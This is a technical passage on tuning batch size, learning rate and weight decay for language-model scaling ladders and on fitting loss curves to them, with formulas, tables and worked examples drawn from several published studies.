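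In practice, doubling the batch halves the number of steps a model needs up to a critical batch size, and beyond it saves less and less, as *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) describes. McCandlish and colleagues relate the steps K and the tokens D that a model needs to reach a given loss by

(K/K_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

To reach a given loss, a model needs at least K_min steps, a limit approached with very large batches, and at least D_min tokens, a limit approached with very small ones. The critical batch size is D_min/K_min. A run at that size takes 2K_min steps and 2D_min tokens, which *Unraveling the Mystery of Scaling Laws* (2024) calls a roughly optimal compromise between time and compute.

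Longer runs favour larger batches because the noise scale rises during training. Once a model has learned the common patterns of text, the gradients from different samples have less in common, so the signal shrinks while the noise does not. In experiments that *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* cites, the critical batch size hardly changed with model size when the number of tokens stayed fixed, and its growth along a compute-optimal series came mostly from the extra tokens.

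Each model on a ladder gets a set number of tokens, and the team wants the lowest final loss. Researchers measure the best batch size directly, because the formula is of limited use in this setting. It implies that the smallest batch is always best, since D falls towards D_min as the batch shrinks. But in sweeps with AdamW, the best batch for a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens is several hundred thousand tokens, and both smaller and larger batches give a higher loss.

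### Why the learning rate moves with the batch

Adam divides each parameter's averaged gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, which is mostly noise when batches are well below the critical size. Doubling the batch size reduces this noise by a factor of √2, so the signal in each update becomes √2 times larger, but a run on the same number of tokens has half as many steps. If the learning rate also rises by a factor of √2, each step makes twice the useful progress and the run gets equally far. The random part of the movement also stays the same, because its variance is proportional to the number of steps times the squared learning rate, as in a random walk.

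Under the square-root rule for Adam, the best learning rate grows as √B, where B is the batch size. The argument for this rule breaks down near the critical batch size, where gradient noise no longer dominates. Because the best learning rate depends on the batch size, a team has to tune the two together. A sweep over batch sizes at one learning rate finds the best batch size for that learning rate, but that pair may be far from the best one.

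### Weight decay as an averaging window

At every step, AdamW multiplies each parameter by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, and then adds the new update. Old updates have shrunk many times, so the parameters amount to a running average of recent updates, as Wang and Aitchison pointed out in 2024. The average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps, or B/(ηλ) tokens. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and batches of 500,000 tokens, that is 10,000 steps, or 5 billion tokens. This window covers a quarter of a 20-billion-token run but only 5% of a 100-billion-token run. As a share of the run, it is

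τ = B ÷ (η × λ × D)

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the best τ depends only on the ratio of tokens to parameters and falls as a power law as the ratio rises. Every model on a fixed-ratio ladder therefore has the same best τ. A team can tune weight decay on the smallest model, calculate τ from it, and set λ = B ÷ (η × τ × D) for the rest, as nanochat does. If the number of tokens grows tenfold while the batch size and learning rate stay the same, the weight decay must fall tenfold.

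In an equal-compute sweep, the ratio of tokens to parameters differs from model to model, and so does the best τ. Using one weight decay for the whole sweep suits the models in the middle better than those at the ends, which can make the loss valley look narrower than it is.

*Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma et al.) explains the trade-off behind τ with a noisy quadratic model, which has a bowl-shaped loss and random noise in the updates. At a constant learning rate, the expected loss has two parts. The initial error shrinks as e^(−2t/τ), where t is the fraction of the run completed, and the loss due to noise levels off at a value proportional to 1/τ. With τ = 1, about 14% of the initial error remains at the end of the run. With τ = 0.1, essentially none remains, but the loss due to noise levels off ten times as high.

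*Power Lines* also gives a formula for the best batch size, 0.0306 × D^0.383 sequences, where D is the number of training tokens and model size has no effect. Training on ten times as many tokens therefore raises the best batch size by a factor of 2.4. If the learning rate then rises by the square-root rule, weight decay must fall by a factor of 6.4 to keep τ constant. The rule for τ holds only up to the critical batch size, so a team that uses larger batches may have to tune weight decay again.

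### Fitting formulas to grids of runs

Most other formulas come from fitting curves to many runs. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, worked in three steps:

1. For each combination of model size and training length, they trained at least 15 models on a grid of learning rates, from 0.00025 to 0.004, and batch sizes, from 16 to 1,024 sequences. They chose the grids so that the lowest loss never fell on an edge.
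2. They fitted a quadratic surface to the losses on each grid and took its lowest point. The raw minimum can only be one of the grid's values, and with noisy losses it may be the wrong one.
3. They regressed the logarithms of the best settings on the logarithms of N and D, which gives a power law in each.

The models had 48 million to 983 million parameters and trained on 6 to 300 billion tokens. The resulting formulas are

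best batch = 0.000099 × N^0.145 × D^0.460 sequences

best learning rate = 0.371 × N^(−0.417) × D^0.086

The batch-size formula accounts for 94% of the variance in the best batch sizes, and the learning-rate formula accounts for 79% of the variance in the best learning rates. The team tested both formulas on a 1.7-billion-parameter model they had left out of the fit. Against the best points on that model's grid, the predicted batch sizes were off by 22% on average and the learning rates by 37%. Against the smoothed minima, the errors were 10% and 28%. Neighbouring grid values differ by a factor of two, so the predictions are about as accurate as the grid could confirm.

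The best-known formula of this kind is Step Law, from Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*:

best batch = 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens

best learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

The project took roughly 3,700 runs and nearly a million GPU hours. The fit used 1,912 of those runs, covering seven model sizes from 59 million to 1 billion parameters and five training lengths from 2 to 100 billion tokens. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.094% of the best found by exhaustive search, or about 0.002 nats at a loss of 2.5. The researchers call the law purely empirical and leave a theoretical derivation to future work.

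Step Law is less accurate outside that range. Romanyukov and colleagues found that its learning rates were typically four times too high for models of 0.25 to 2 million parameters, and refitted it on 815 runs. Their fit gives a best batch size of 0.00036 × D^0.931 tokens and a best learning rate of 0.0985 × N^(−0.508) × D^0.238. Model size again had no detectable effect on the best batch size (p = 0.87), but batch size grew much faster with D than in Step Law, where the exponent is 0.571.

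Step Law's error shrinks as the models grow, from a factor of 5.0 at 0.25 million parameters to 3.3 at 2 million. When extrapolated to a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the two learning-rate formulas differ by only a third. The true relationship is probably a gentle curve on a log-log plot, which a straight line approximates well over a limited range. The small-model study is also limited because it used a single random seed for each run, a corpus of simple children's stories, and a warm-up of 5% of each run instead of Step Law's fixed 2,000 steps.

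### Where the formulas disagree

The table shows how each formula changes the settings between two models on a fixed-ratio ladder when the larger model has ten times the parameters and training tokens. The formula of Porian and colleagues depends only on model size. The last column is calculated with weight decay held constant.

| Formula | Batch size | Learning rate | τ at constant weight decay |
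|---|---|---|---|
| Porian and colleagues | × 5.0 | × 0.44 | × 1.16 |
| *Power Lines* | × 2.4 | set by µP | kept constant by adjusting weight decay |
| Step Law | × 3.7 | × 0.39 | × 0.95 |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | × 4.0 | × 0.47 | × 0.86 |
| Romanyukov and colleagues | × 8.5 | × 0.54 | × 1.59 |

The batch sizes differ by a factor of more than three, but τ barely changes under three of the four formulas that give a learning rate. Step Law implies that τ is proportional to N^0.71 × D^(−0.74), and the OpenEuroLLM formulas give N^0.56 × D^(−0.63). Both are close to a power of D/N alone. If weight decay was constant within these grids, these results independently support *Power Lines*, because neither team was trying to measure τ. The formulas for very small models fit the pattern less well, though their exponents have the same signs.

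Much of the disagreement over batch size comes from noise, because the loss is flat near its minimum. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* estimates that the batch sizes that waste at most 5% of compute span about a factor of four, and the best batch size in a single sweep can fall almost anywhere in that range. In the same paper, a power law fitted directly to the best batch sizes in Step Law's data had an exponent of 0.584 with all runs and 0.468 without the longest run at each model size. A difference of 0.1 between two published exponents therefore means little.

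Learning-rate schedules explain part of the remaining difference. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, Step Law and the OpenEuroLLM formulas give almost the same batch size, about 440,000 and 450,000 tokens, but learning rates of 0.0010 and 0.0005. Step Law's runs used a cosine schedule, whose average rate is about half its peak. The OpenEuroLLM runs held the peak rate until the last 20% of training, so their average was close to the peak. The two formulas therefore give similar average rates.

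Whether the best learning rate rises or falls with training length depends on how the batch size changes. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best rate falls roughly as D^(−0.24) with training length D at a fixed batch size, and rises roughly as B^0.80 with batch size B. They also found that the best batch size grows as D^0.46. If the batch size follows that optimum, the learning rate's exponent on D becomes −0.24 + 0.80 × 0.46 = +0.13, close to the +0.09 that they fitted directly. A team whose hardware dictates the batch size therefore needs a learning-rate formula for that batch size, because a formula for the jointly best pair may change the rate in the wrong direction. The exponent of 0.80 on batch size is also well above the 0.5 of the square-root rule.

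Tuning on checkpoints from before the final decay of the learning rate can also select the wrong rate. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best learning rate was up to four times higher after the decay than before it. Before the decay, the best rate was always the smallest one on the grid, so the true optimum may have been lower still. A high rate adds noise, which helps the model explore early on and disappears as the rate falls. Earlier work on diffusion language models had concluded that the decay leaves the best settings largely unchanged. Tuning before the decay would save compute, since the runs that lowered the rate at the end took about 79% of all compute in the OpenEuroLLM project. However, the benefit of the decay grew with model size and training length, so a ladder tuned without it would have errors that increase towards its largest models.

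### A sweep with one dial instead of two

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to tune learning rate and weight decay on a fixed-ratio ladder with less compute. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters. It is trained with AdamC, a variant of Adam in which weight decay removes a share of each weight at every step. That share is set independently of the learning rate, then scaled by the square of the learning-rate schedule.

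The method relies on the normalization layers, which rescale the output of most weight matrices. Making such a matrix longer has little effect on the network, so what matters is how far each update turns it relative to its length. Updates lengthen the matrix and weight decay shortens it, until the two balance at a length of

‖W‖ = η × ‖U‖ ÷ √(2λ)

where ‖U‖ is the size of the optimizer's update before the learning rate multiplies it. The update relative to the matrix is then η × ‖U‖ ÷ ‖W‖ = √(2λ). The learning rate cancels out, and in the steady state the weight decay alone sets how fast the matrix turns. Beam's peak weight decay was 1.81 × 10⁻⁴, so at the peak each step moved a matrix by about 1.9% of its length.

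The team therefore varied a single multiplier α, scaling the learning rate by α and the weight decay by α², which changes how fast the weight matrices rotate but not their norm. Six values of α from 0.5 to 1.41 replaced a grid of 36 runs, and the team fitted a parabola to the six losses to find the best α at each of four model sizes. The team also tried changing only the norm, by varying the learning rate at constant weight decay, but dropped this sweep because the loss was generally flat.

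The rule for other model sizes and training lengths combines the square-root rule for batch size B with an exponent for training length D from earlier work. The learning rate scales as D^(−0.32) × B^0.5, and the weight decay scales as the square of that, D^(−0.64) × B. Each also has a factor for model size, which Reflection AI fitted to sweeps on the small models. On a fixed-ratio ladder, the rule agrees with *Power Lines* if the weight decay also falls as N^(−0.36), because τ is then constant. In the final run, which used about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, the averaging window at the peak was about 5,500 steps, or 1.2% of the run's 473,000 steps.

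At a fixed batch size, Reflection's learning rate scales with training length to the power −0.32, which lies between the −0.24 of the OpenEuroLLM runs and the −0.5 of Complete(d)P. If the batch size also grows as D^0.571, where D is the number of training tokens, as in Step Law, Reflection's learning rate hardly depends on training length. The learning rates from Reflection's rule and Step Law then differ by a further factor of about two for each tenfold increase in tokens at a given model size.

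### The text that measures the loss

All these formulas define the best settings as those with the lowest loss, but which settings those are can depend on the text used to measure the loss. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, trained with Muon. The team fitted its scaling law to models with about 5 and 10 billion total parameters, trained on 100 to 600 billion tokens. At first it measured the loss on text held out from the training data, as most teams do.

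To test the prediction, the team trained one model for 2 trillion tokens with the recommended batch of 16 million tokens, and another with half that batch and a learning rate lower by a factor of √2. If the recommended batch had been close to the best, halving it should not have helped. The model trained with the smaller batch scored 64.44% on average, against 63.98% for the other. It was significantly better on ten benchmarks, significantly worse on one and not significantly different on 48. At the team's 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant differences among 59 benchmarks, so ten in one direction is evidence that the smaller batch was better. Step Law, although fitted to AdamW, gives a batch of about 6 million tokens for this run, much closer to the one that did better.

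The team then checked how often ranking its runs by loss on different texts agreed with ranking them by benchmark scores. The agreement was 42% for held-out training text, 87% for selected web text, 93% for text from benchmarks and 94% for selected code. The code figure is partly circular, since the team chose the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks. The choice of text also had a large effect on the predicted learning rate, which at a batch of 33 million tokens was 0.00051 with the original text and 0.00082 ± 0.00021 with the revised sets. Because no single dataset was clearly the best, the team averaged the predictions from several.

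In a large preliminary run at the higher learning rate that the law predicted, activations in the expert layers grew rapidly and the loss spiked, though smaller models had shown no such instability. The team reproduced the failure in a model with fewer layers but the full width, then fixed it with a small penalty on large activations. The best learning rate found with small models can therefore be unstable at full width. In 2-trillion-token tests, the new settings raised the average benchmark score from 68.6% to 69.1%. Mathematics improved by about three points, and programming fell by about one.

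### Putting the batch size into the loss

Another approach puts the batch size into the formula for the loss. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* splits the training tokens into M tokens per batch and K steps, so that D = M × K:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·M^(−β) + G·K^(−γ)

Here B and G are constants. The term in M is the loss due to noisy gradients, and the term in K is the loss due to too few updates. With D fixed, a larger batch reduces the first and increases the second, and their sum is lowest when M is proportional to D^(γ/(β+γ)). The best batch size and the number of steps therefore both grow with training length. The best batch size does not depend on model size, which is also the case in Step Law. This formula gives a best batch size larger than one, unlike the older critical-batch formula.

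When fitted to Step Law's runs, the formula gives an exponent of 0.566 for the best batch size, compared with 0.571 from the direct method. Its main advantage is that it needs less data, because the fit uses every run, whereas the direct method needs a full sweep of batch sizes to get one data point. With only two batch sizes per combination of model size and training length, or 28% of the data, the formula still gave an exponent of 0.555, while the direct method gave 0.21. Each batch size still needs its own sweep of learning rates, and the full dataset has about 3,000 runs before the best rates are selected.

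The formula predicts the best batch size better than it predicts the loss. Its estimate of the irreducible loss on Step Law's data was close to zero, which can't be right for natural text, and its loss predictions were inaccurate for very short and very long runs. It should not replace the curve that a team fits to its ladder.

A noisy quadratic model can also predict how batch size affects the loss. It simulates an optimizer descending a bowl-shaped surface with random errors in the gradient, so it needs no separate terms for the effects of batch size and number of steps. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* found that such a model matched real networks closely and ran in seconds. The model correctly predicted that Adam would benefit from larger batches than simpler optimizers do. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026)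 applies the idea to forecasting the losses of large models.

### What mistuned settings do to a fitted curve

The work of Kaplan and colleagues is a classic example of a scaling law distorted by bad settings. In one of their plots, the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.88, even steeper than the 0.73 exponent in their main recommendation. Porian and colleagues got almost the same 0.88 exponent when they copied the original batch size and schedule. They trained every model with batches of 524,288 tokens and a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens, and the learning rate reached zero only after 131 billion tokens. They then counted the compute of the output head, shortened the warm-up and tuned the optimizer for each model size, one change at a time. These changes brought the exponent close to the 0.5 of Hoffmann and colleagues.

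The original settings hurt short runs. A model trained on 2 billion tokens under this schedule uses 79% of them for warm-up, and its batch is more than four times the 119,000 tokens that Step Law gives for a run of that length. At small compute budgets, the best model size in a sweep is therefore too low, because smaller models train on more tokens and are hurt less. This bias shrinks as the budget grows, so the best model size appears to increase faster with compute than it really does.

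A fixed-ratio ladder can have the same problem, because its smallest models have the shortest runs. Suppose a team copies its settings from a large model and the smallest model's loss comes out 3.6% too high. That was the median penalty for using Step Law's settings on very small models in the first round of Romanyukov and colleagues' experiments. Under the Chinchilla constants, a model of 100 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter would have a reducible loss of 1.92 instead of 1.80. A power law fitted through that model and a correctly tuned model of 800 million parameters would have a compute exponent of 0.169 instead of 0.153. Extrapolated to 1,000 times the larger model's compute, it would give a loss about 0.035 nats too low.

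Scaling the batch size matters more when the ladder covers a wider range of model sizes. On the five-rung ladder described earlier, from 50 to 800 million parameters, the best batch size grows about fivefold under Step Law. A single batch size chosen for the middle rung is then off by a factor of at most 2.2 at either end, which wastes roughly 5% of compute there. Over the 117-fold range of Cerebras-GPT, the best batch size grows about 15-fold under Step Law, and no single value is close to the best for every model.

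### Matching loss curves as a check

The loss curves described in the previous section, each divided by its final value, also give a quick test of whether a team has scaled τ consistently, because their shape depends on τ. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately on a 610-million-parameter model and found that runs with the same τ had very similar curves, whichever setting had changed. With a larger τ, the loss falls more at the start of training and less at the end.

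Meta trained the Llama 2 models with different ratios of tokens to parameters and different values of τ, and the models do not share a curve. A mismatch like this suggests that losses from models of different sizes may not belong on one scaling curve.

The test cannot show that τ is at its best value, because models that all have the same wrong τ will also match. A team still has to find the best τ on a small model. The test is meant for µP-style parameterizations, and the published evidence covers models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. It can also help find the cause of a fault. In the faulty 1.8-billion-parameter run, the curve began to diverge from a smaller model's about 60% of the way through training, just when the job had restarted on different hardware resources. This led the team to a numerical error that occurred only at certain batch splits, and they restarted the run from an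 earlier checkpoint.

The same regularity reduces the compute needed for tuning. Batch size sweeps usually keep weight decay constant, which changes τ from run to run, so the best run halfway through training may not be the best at the end. When Bergsma and colleagues adjusted weight decay to hold τ constant, the ranking of the runs stayed the same, and they could pick the best batch size after about 25% of training.

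For sweeps where τ has to vary, such as those of weight decay, the team fitted a formula for the shape of the loss curve to runs of a 111-million-parameter model and used it to predict the final loss of partly trained larger models. In a weight decay sweep at 3.3 billion parameters, these predictions identified a nearly optimal setting after 10% of training. At 1.7 billion parameters, they needed 30% of training to do so, and choosing the run with the lowest loss at that point failed.

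## Fitting a curve to the ladder

Once every rung has finished training, a team fits a curve to the compute and final loss of its few runs, then extends the curve to larger compute budgets. The forecast can be far less certain than the losses it is based on.

### A curve with a floor

At a fixed ratio k and with α = β, the three-term law reduces, as before, to a floor plus one power of compute:

L = E + a·C^(−γ), where γ = α/2 and a = (A + B·k^(−α)) · (6k)^(α/2)

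Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss, L − E, by 10^(−γ). The constant a combines A and B, which cannot be determined separately from runs at a single ratio.

The one-variable law works well even if α and β differ somewhat. With the published Chinchilla constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the effective exponent on compute is 0.152 for a model of 400 million parameters and 0.150 for one of 70 billion. Suppose three rungs, spaced a factor of ten apart in compute and the largest with 400 million parameters, had exactly the losses that those constants give. The fitted floor would be 1.705 instead of 1.69, and the forecast for 1,000 times the top rung's compute would be too high by less than 0.003 nats.

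Three rungs a decade apart are also enough to solve for the constants by hand. Suppose their losses are 4.00, 3.40 and 2.98. The first step lowers the loss by 0.60 and the second by 0.42, which is 0.70 times as much. Under the law, each drop is 0.70 times the one before, so 10^(−γ) = 0.70 and γ = 0.155. The remaining drops form a geometric series that sums to 0.98, so the floor is E = 2.98 − 0.98 = 2.00. The forecast loss three decades past the top rung is 2.00 + 0.98 × 0.70³ = 2.34.

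A common alternative is a straight line on logarithmic axes, which amounts to setting E to zero. The best line for these three rungs comes within 0.035 nats of each, so it looks like a good fit. But three decades past the top rung, it forecasts a loss of 1.91, which is below the fitted floor and 0.43 lower than the forecast from the fit that includes E. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page that forecasts mathematics loss for Marin's Delphi models, offers both fits and warns that the line gives too low a loss at very large compute because it has no floor.

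Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found that fitting a line to logarithms was very common. They advise against it because taking logarithms also changes the distribution of the errors and exaggerates those at small values.

### How an error in one rung grows

Suppose random variation had made the loss at the top rung 2.99 instead of 2.98. The drops are then 0.60 and 0.41, the floor rises to 2.11 and the forecast rises to 2.39. A 0.3% error in one loss causes a 2.2% error in the forecast. The change is larger in terms of compute, since the original curve reaches 2.39 with 40% of the compute the new curve needs.

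The formula for the floor explains why it is so sensitive. If d₁ and d₂ are the two drops and L₃ is the top rung's loss, then

E = L₃ − d₂² ÷ (d₁ − d₂)

The denominator is the difference between two drops in loss, only 0.18 here, so an error of 0.01 in a single loss changes it noticeably. An error in the middle rung's loss matters most because it affects both drops. Raising that loss by 0.01 lowers the forecast by 0.06.

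If every loss has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, the floor has a standard deviation of about 20σ and the forecast about 8.3σ. With the scatter of 0.01 to 0.05 nats that Czech and colleagues took from six real sweeps, the forecast in the example has a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.4 nats. At the upper end, the forecast is nearly useless because the expected improvement over the top rung is only 0.64 nats.

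### What the fit minimizes

With more than three rungs, a curve of this form will not normally pass through every point, so the team has to decide how to measure the error of a fit. A least-squares fit uses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and measured losses, taken either in the loss itself or in its logarithm.

Least squares on the loss is right if the random error is equally large, in nats, on every rung, and least squares on the logarithm of the loss is right if the error is a constant percentage of the loss. In the worked example, when the logarithm is fitted, a miss of 0.01 nats on the top rung adds 1.8 times as much to the sum of squares as the same miss on the bottom rung. Czech and colleagues found no strong evidence in most of their six sweeps that the scatter varied with compute, which supports fitting the loss itself. In *Ambiguous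 Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) prefer the logarithm because, in their experience, fits to it forecast larger runs more accurately, though they call this observation anecdotal.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the logarithm of the model's loss using a Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size. This keeps one bad run from dominating the fit. They set the threshold at 0.001, or about 0.1% of the model's loss. At typical losses, scatter of 0.01 to 0.05 nats is several times larger than this threshold, so their fit comes close to minimizing the sum of absolute errors.

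The choice of error measure changes the fitted floor. On the 217 Chinchilla runs, Czech and colleagues obtained a floor of 1.905 with squared errors in the loss, 1.893 with squared errors in its logarithm, and 1.827 with a Huber loss on the untransformed values. The exponent for the best model size changed little, from 0.557 to 0.567. The error measure therefore matters more for forecasting loss than for dividing compute between parameters and tokens.

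### Scanning the exponent

Only γ makes the one-variable law hard to fit. Once γ has a value, the law is a straight line in C^(−γ), and linear regression gives the best E and a exactly. Variable projection uses this fact:

1. Choose a value of γ and calculate x = C^(−γ) for every rung.
2. Fit the line L = E + a·x by linear regression.
3. Record the sum of squared errors.
4. Repeat for values of γ from 0.01 to 0.60 in steps of 0.001, and keep the value with the smallest sum.

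Measuring compute in units such as 10¹⁸ FLOPs keeps x and a at manageable sizes. The team should also constrain a to be positive and E to lie between zero and the lowest measured loss. If the best fit lies on one of these limits, the runs do not determine that constant, and the forecast depends on where the team set the limit.

The scan also gives every curve that fits almost as well as the best one. The table shows five values of γ for the worked example and the log-log line for comparison.

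| γ | Fitted floor E | Largest miss on any rung | Forecast three decades up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.22 | 0.021 | 2.10 |
| 0.125 | 1.66 | 0.011 | 2.21 |
| 0.155 | 2.00 | 0.000 | 2.34 |
| 0.180 | 2.20 | 0.009 | 2.42 |
| 0.200 | 2.32 | 0.017 | 2.49 |
| Log-log line | 0 | 0.035 | 1.91 |

The first five curves all fit every rung to within about 0.02 nats, which is well inside the scatter of real runs, but their floors differ by up to 1.10 nats and their forecasts by up to 0.39 nats.

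Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the full three-term law by variable projection, which searches over α and β and solves for E, A and B by linear regression for each pair tried. They measured the benefit with the condition number, which compares the steepest direction of the error surface with the flattest. When it is high, some constants can change a lot with little effect on the error, so an optimizer may stop before finding their correct values. On one noise-free test surface, searching for all five constants at once gave a condition number of 3.5 × 10¹¹, and the flattest directions were almost entirely A and B. Searching over α and β alone reduced it to about 11.

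The smaller search also allows a finer grid of starting points. A grid of 1,024 points has 32 values for each of two exponents, but only four for each of five constants. In 9,216 noisy simulated fits per method, the worst error in the exponent for model size was 34% with variable projection, 44% with the method of Hoffmann and colleagues, and 296% with a five-constant search from one random starting point. The researchers used noise of 0.05 to 0.2 nats and deliberately placed the simulated runs off centre. Errors this large should therefore be rare on a careful ladder, and the ranking of the methods is more informative than the size of their errors.

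Variable projection needs squared errors in the loss rather than in its logarithm, because taking the logarithm of E + a·x makes the problem nonlinear in E and a. Mlodozeniec and Frei count this as a drawback. Weighting each squared error by 1/L² is a simple workaround. It keeps the regression linear and, for errors of a percent or two, gives nearly the same result as a least-squares fit to the logarithm.

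### Starting points and rival curves

Most teams instead use a general optimizer, which starts from a guess and adjusts the constants to reduce the error until it stops improving. The optimizer can stop in a local minimum, where every small change makes the fit worse but a very different set of constants would fit better. Teams usually guard against this by starting from many points and keeping the best result. Hoffmann and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points.

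The fitted law can depend on the constants from which the optimizer starts. Li and colleagues refitted the three-term law to 245 runs that earlier researchers had recovered from the Chinchilla paper. When they started from the published constants, the optimizer returned almost exactly the published law, although searching from a full grid of starting points gave a fit with a smaller error. On their own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the full grid often gave the law furthest from the published one.

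The same researchers surveyed 51 papers and found that few gave enough detail to check such choices. Of the 51, 45 had a quantified scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 released their analysis code. Most papers that stated the number of data points used fewer than 50, and most did not meaningfully test their law.

Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote a search that shows how close the best fit is to the true optimum, which trying many starting points does not. They rewrite the law so that raising any constant never lowers a predicted loss. Given a box of constants, meaning a range for each one, the lowest and highest predictions come from setting every constant to its minimum or every constant to its maximum. These two sets of predictions give a lower bound on the error of any curve in the box. The program discards boxes that cannot beat the best curve found so far and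 splits the rest, until that curve is provably within a chosen margin of the optimum.

They used it to check the usual method on four ladders and sweeps from the literature, including Chinchilla, Llama 3 and Delphi. With 3,125 starting points, the method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. On the Llama 3 data, a grid of 32 starting points gave a lower error than the grid of 3,125, because the larger grid did not contain the smaller one's points.

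Even with a perfect optimizer, very different curves can fit almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei generated ten noisy losses between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs and found two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum. At 300 times the largest run's compute, the two curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. The researchers designed the data to allow this, so the example is not typical. The true curve changed slope partway and had no floor, so the fitted law had the wrong shape.

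Their results on the four real datasets are better evidence. Among three-term curves that fitted at least as well as the usual method's result, the compute needed for a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this range exists because the usual method did not find the best possible fit. But the search for extreme curves was only local, so the true ranges could be wider.

The curve is nearly flat at that point, so a large change in compute can make only a small difference to the loss. In the worked example, increasing compute tenfold beyond the forecast lowers the loss by only 0.10 nats. A forecast can therefore predict the loss accurately enough and still give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

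### Seeds, sizes and spacing

The number of runs a ladder needs depends on the noise in each loss, which comes partly from the random seed that sets the initial weights. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) reports variation of up to 3.5% of the loss between random restarts, citing a 2021 study. At a loss of 3.0, that is about 0.1 nats. The typical spread is probably much smaller, because the scatter in the sweeps that Czech and colleagues examined is only 0.01 to 0.05 nats, and that should already include differences between seeds as well as any misfit of the curve. The repeated seeds in jkminder's ladder allow a direct measurement of this spread at nanochat's scale.

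The table shows how much each ladder reduces the forecast error, assuming the curve from the worked example. Every ladder has the same top rung, and the forecast is for three orders of magnitude past it.

| Ladder | Forecast error, as a multiple of the error in one run's loss |
|---|---|
| Three rungs over two decades | 8.3 |
| Five rungs over the same two decades | 7.2 |
| Three rungs over two decades, with four seeds at each of the two smaller sizes | 6.1 |
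| Five rungs over four decades | 2.5 |
| Three rungs over two decades, with γ known in advance | 1.7 |

Widening the ladder's range improves the estimates of γ and E far more than adding rungs inside it, because the curvature that determines them becomes easier to see. The two extra small rungs of the four-decade ladder add only about 0.1% to its compute.

Choshen and colleagues recommend at least five models, which can be small, and advise training more sizes instead of repeating a size with different seeds. They base this on 485 published models in more than 40 families. For each family they fitted the three-term law to all sizes except the largest, then compared its forecast with the largest model's loss. More models usually improved the forecast. Larger ones helped too, but not reliably, because a single unusual run, such as Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, could spoil the fit. Testing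 the forecast with each model left out in turn did not identify such runs. They leave open how to space the sizes.

In the worked example, repeating seeds reduces error slightly more than adding sizes. Over two decades, the four-seed and five-rung ladders each use about 30% more compute than the basic one. However, a curve with three constants passes exactly through three points, so a three-rung ladder can never show that the law is wrong. A sensible plan is to train at least five sizes and repeat the smallest ones.

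Choshen and colleagues found that the best forecast error was typically 4%. They consider this good enough for many decisions, because they found no widely adopted model change that was motivated by a smaller difference. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%. But 4% is a large error on a flat curve. In the worked example, lowering a loss of 2.34 by 4% takes about eight times the compute, far more than most recipe changes save.

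### Borrowing constants

Knowing γ in advance reduces the forecast error more than any other option in the table, and a team might take its value from an earlier ladder. Choshen and colleagues found some support for doing so, since the five constants of the three-term law varied together across model families, and three combinations of them explained 99.49% of the variation.

They also tested the idea by taking A and α from earlier work and fitting only the remaining constants to each new family. For the OLMo models, a fit to checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model predicted the 7-billion-parameter model's loss with an error below 1%. For the OPT models, the same approach was off by 37% when extrapolating from 8.7 to 175 billion parameters. Borrowing a constant removes noise but can introduce a bias that the new runs are too noisy to reveal. A team can check for this bias by fitting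 the curve with γ free and with γ fixed. If the two forecasts differ by more than the noise explains, the borrowed exponent may be wrong.

### Which runs to leave out

The advantage of a wide ladder depends on whether its smallest models follow the same law as the rest. They may not, because the vocabulary tables hold most of the parameters in a very small model, and rules for setting the learning rate and batch size may fail at that size. On the four-decade ladder in the table, if the smallest model's loss were 0.1 nats too high, the forecast would rise by about 0.07 nats.

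Several studies surveyed by Li and colleagues drop their smallest models or other outliers before fitting. Choshen and colleagues found that the four smallest models in the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families were enough to forecast the largest with an error below 10%, but the smallest Pythia models were poor predictors. A team can refit the curve without its smallest model to see how far the forecast moves, but it should set the rule for dropping models before it sees the results, because otherwise it can easily end up choosing the forecast it prefers.

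Intermediate checkpoints provide more data for little extra compute, and Choshen and colleagues found that using them substantially improved forecasts. They advise discarding checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens, when losses can spike. Doing so reduced the error for OPT and Pythia from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%.

That advice suits models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. On the five-rung ladder described earlier, the 400-million-parameter model trains on only 8 billion tokens, so the rule would keep only checkpoints from the largest model. Each checkpoint also has a lower ratio of tokens to parameters than the finished run, so checkpoints do not belong on a one-variable curve. They can help to fit the three-term law, which has separate terms for parameters and tokens.

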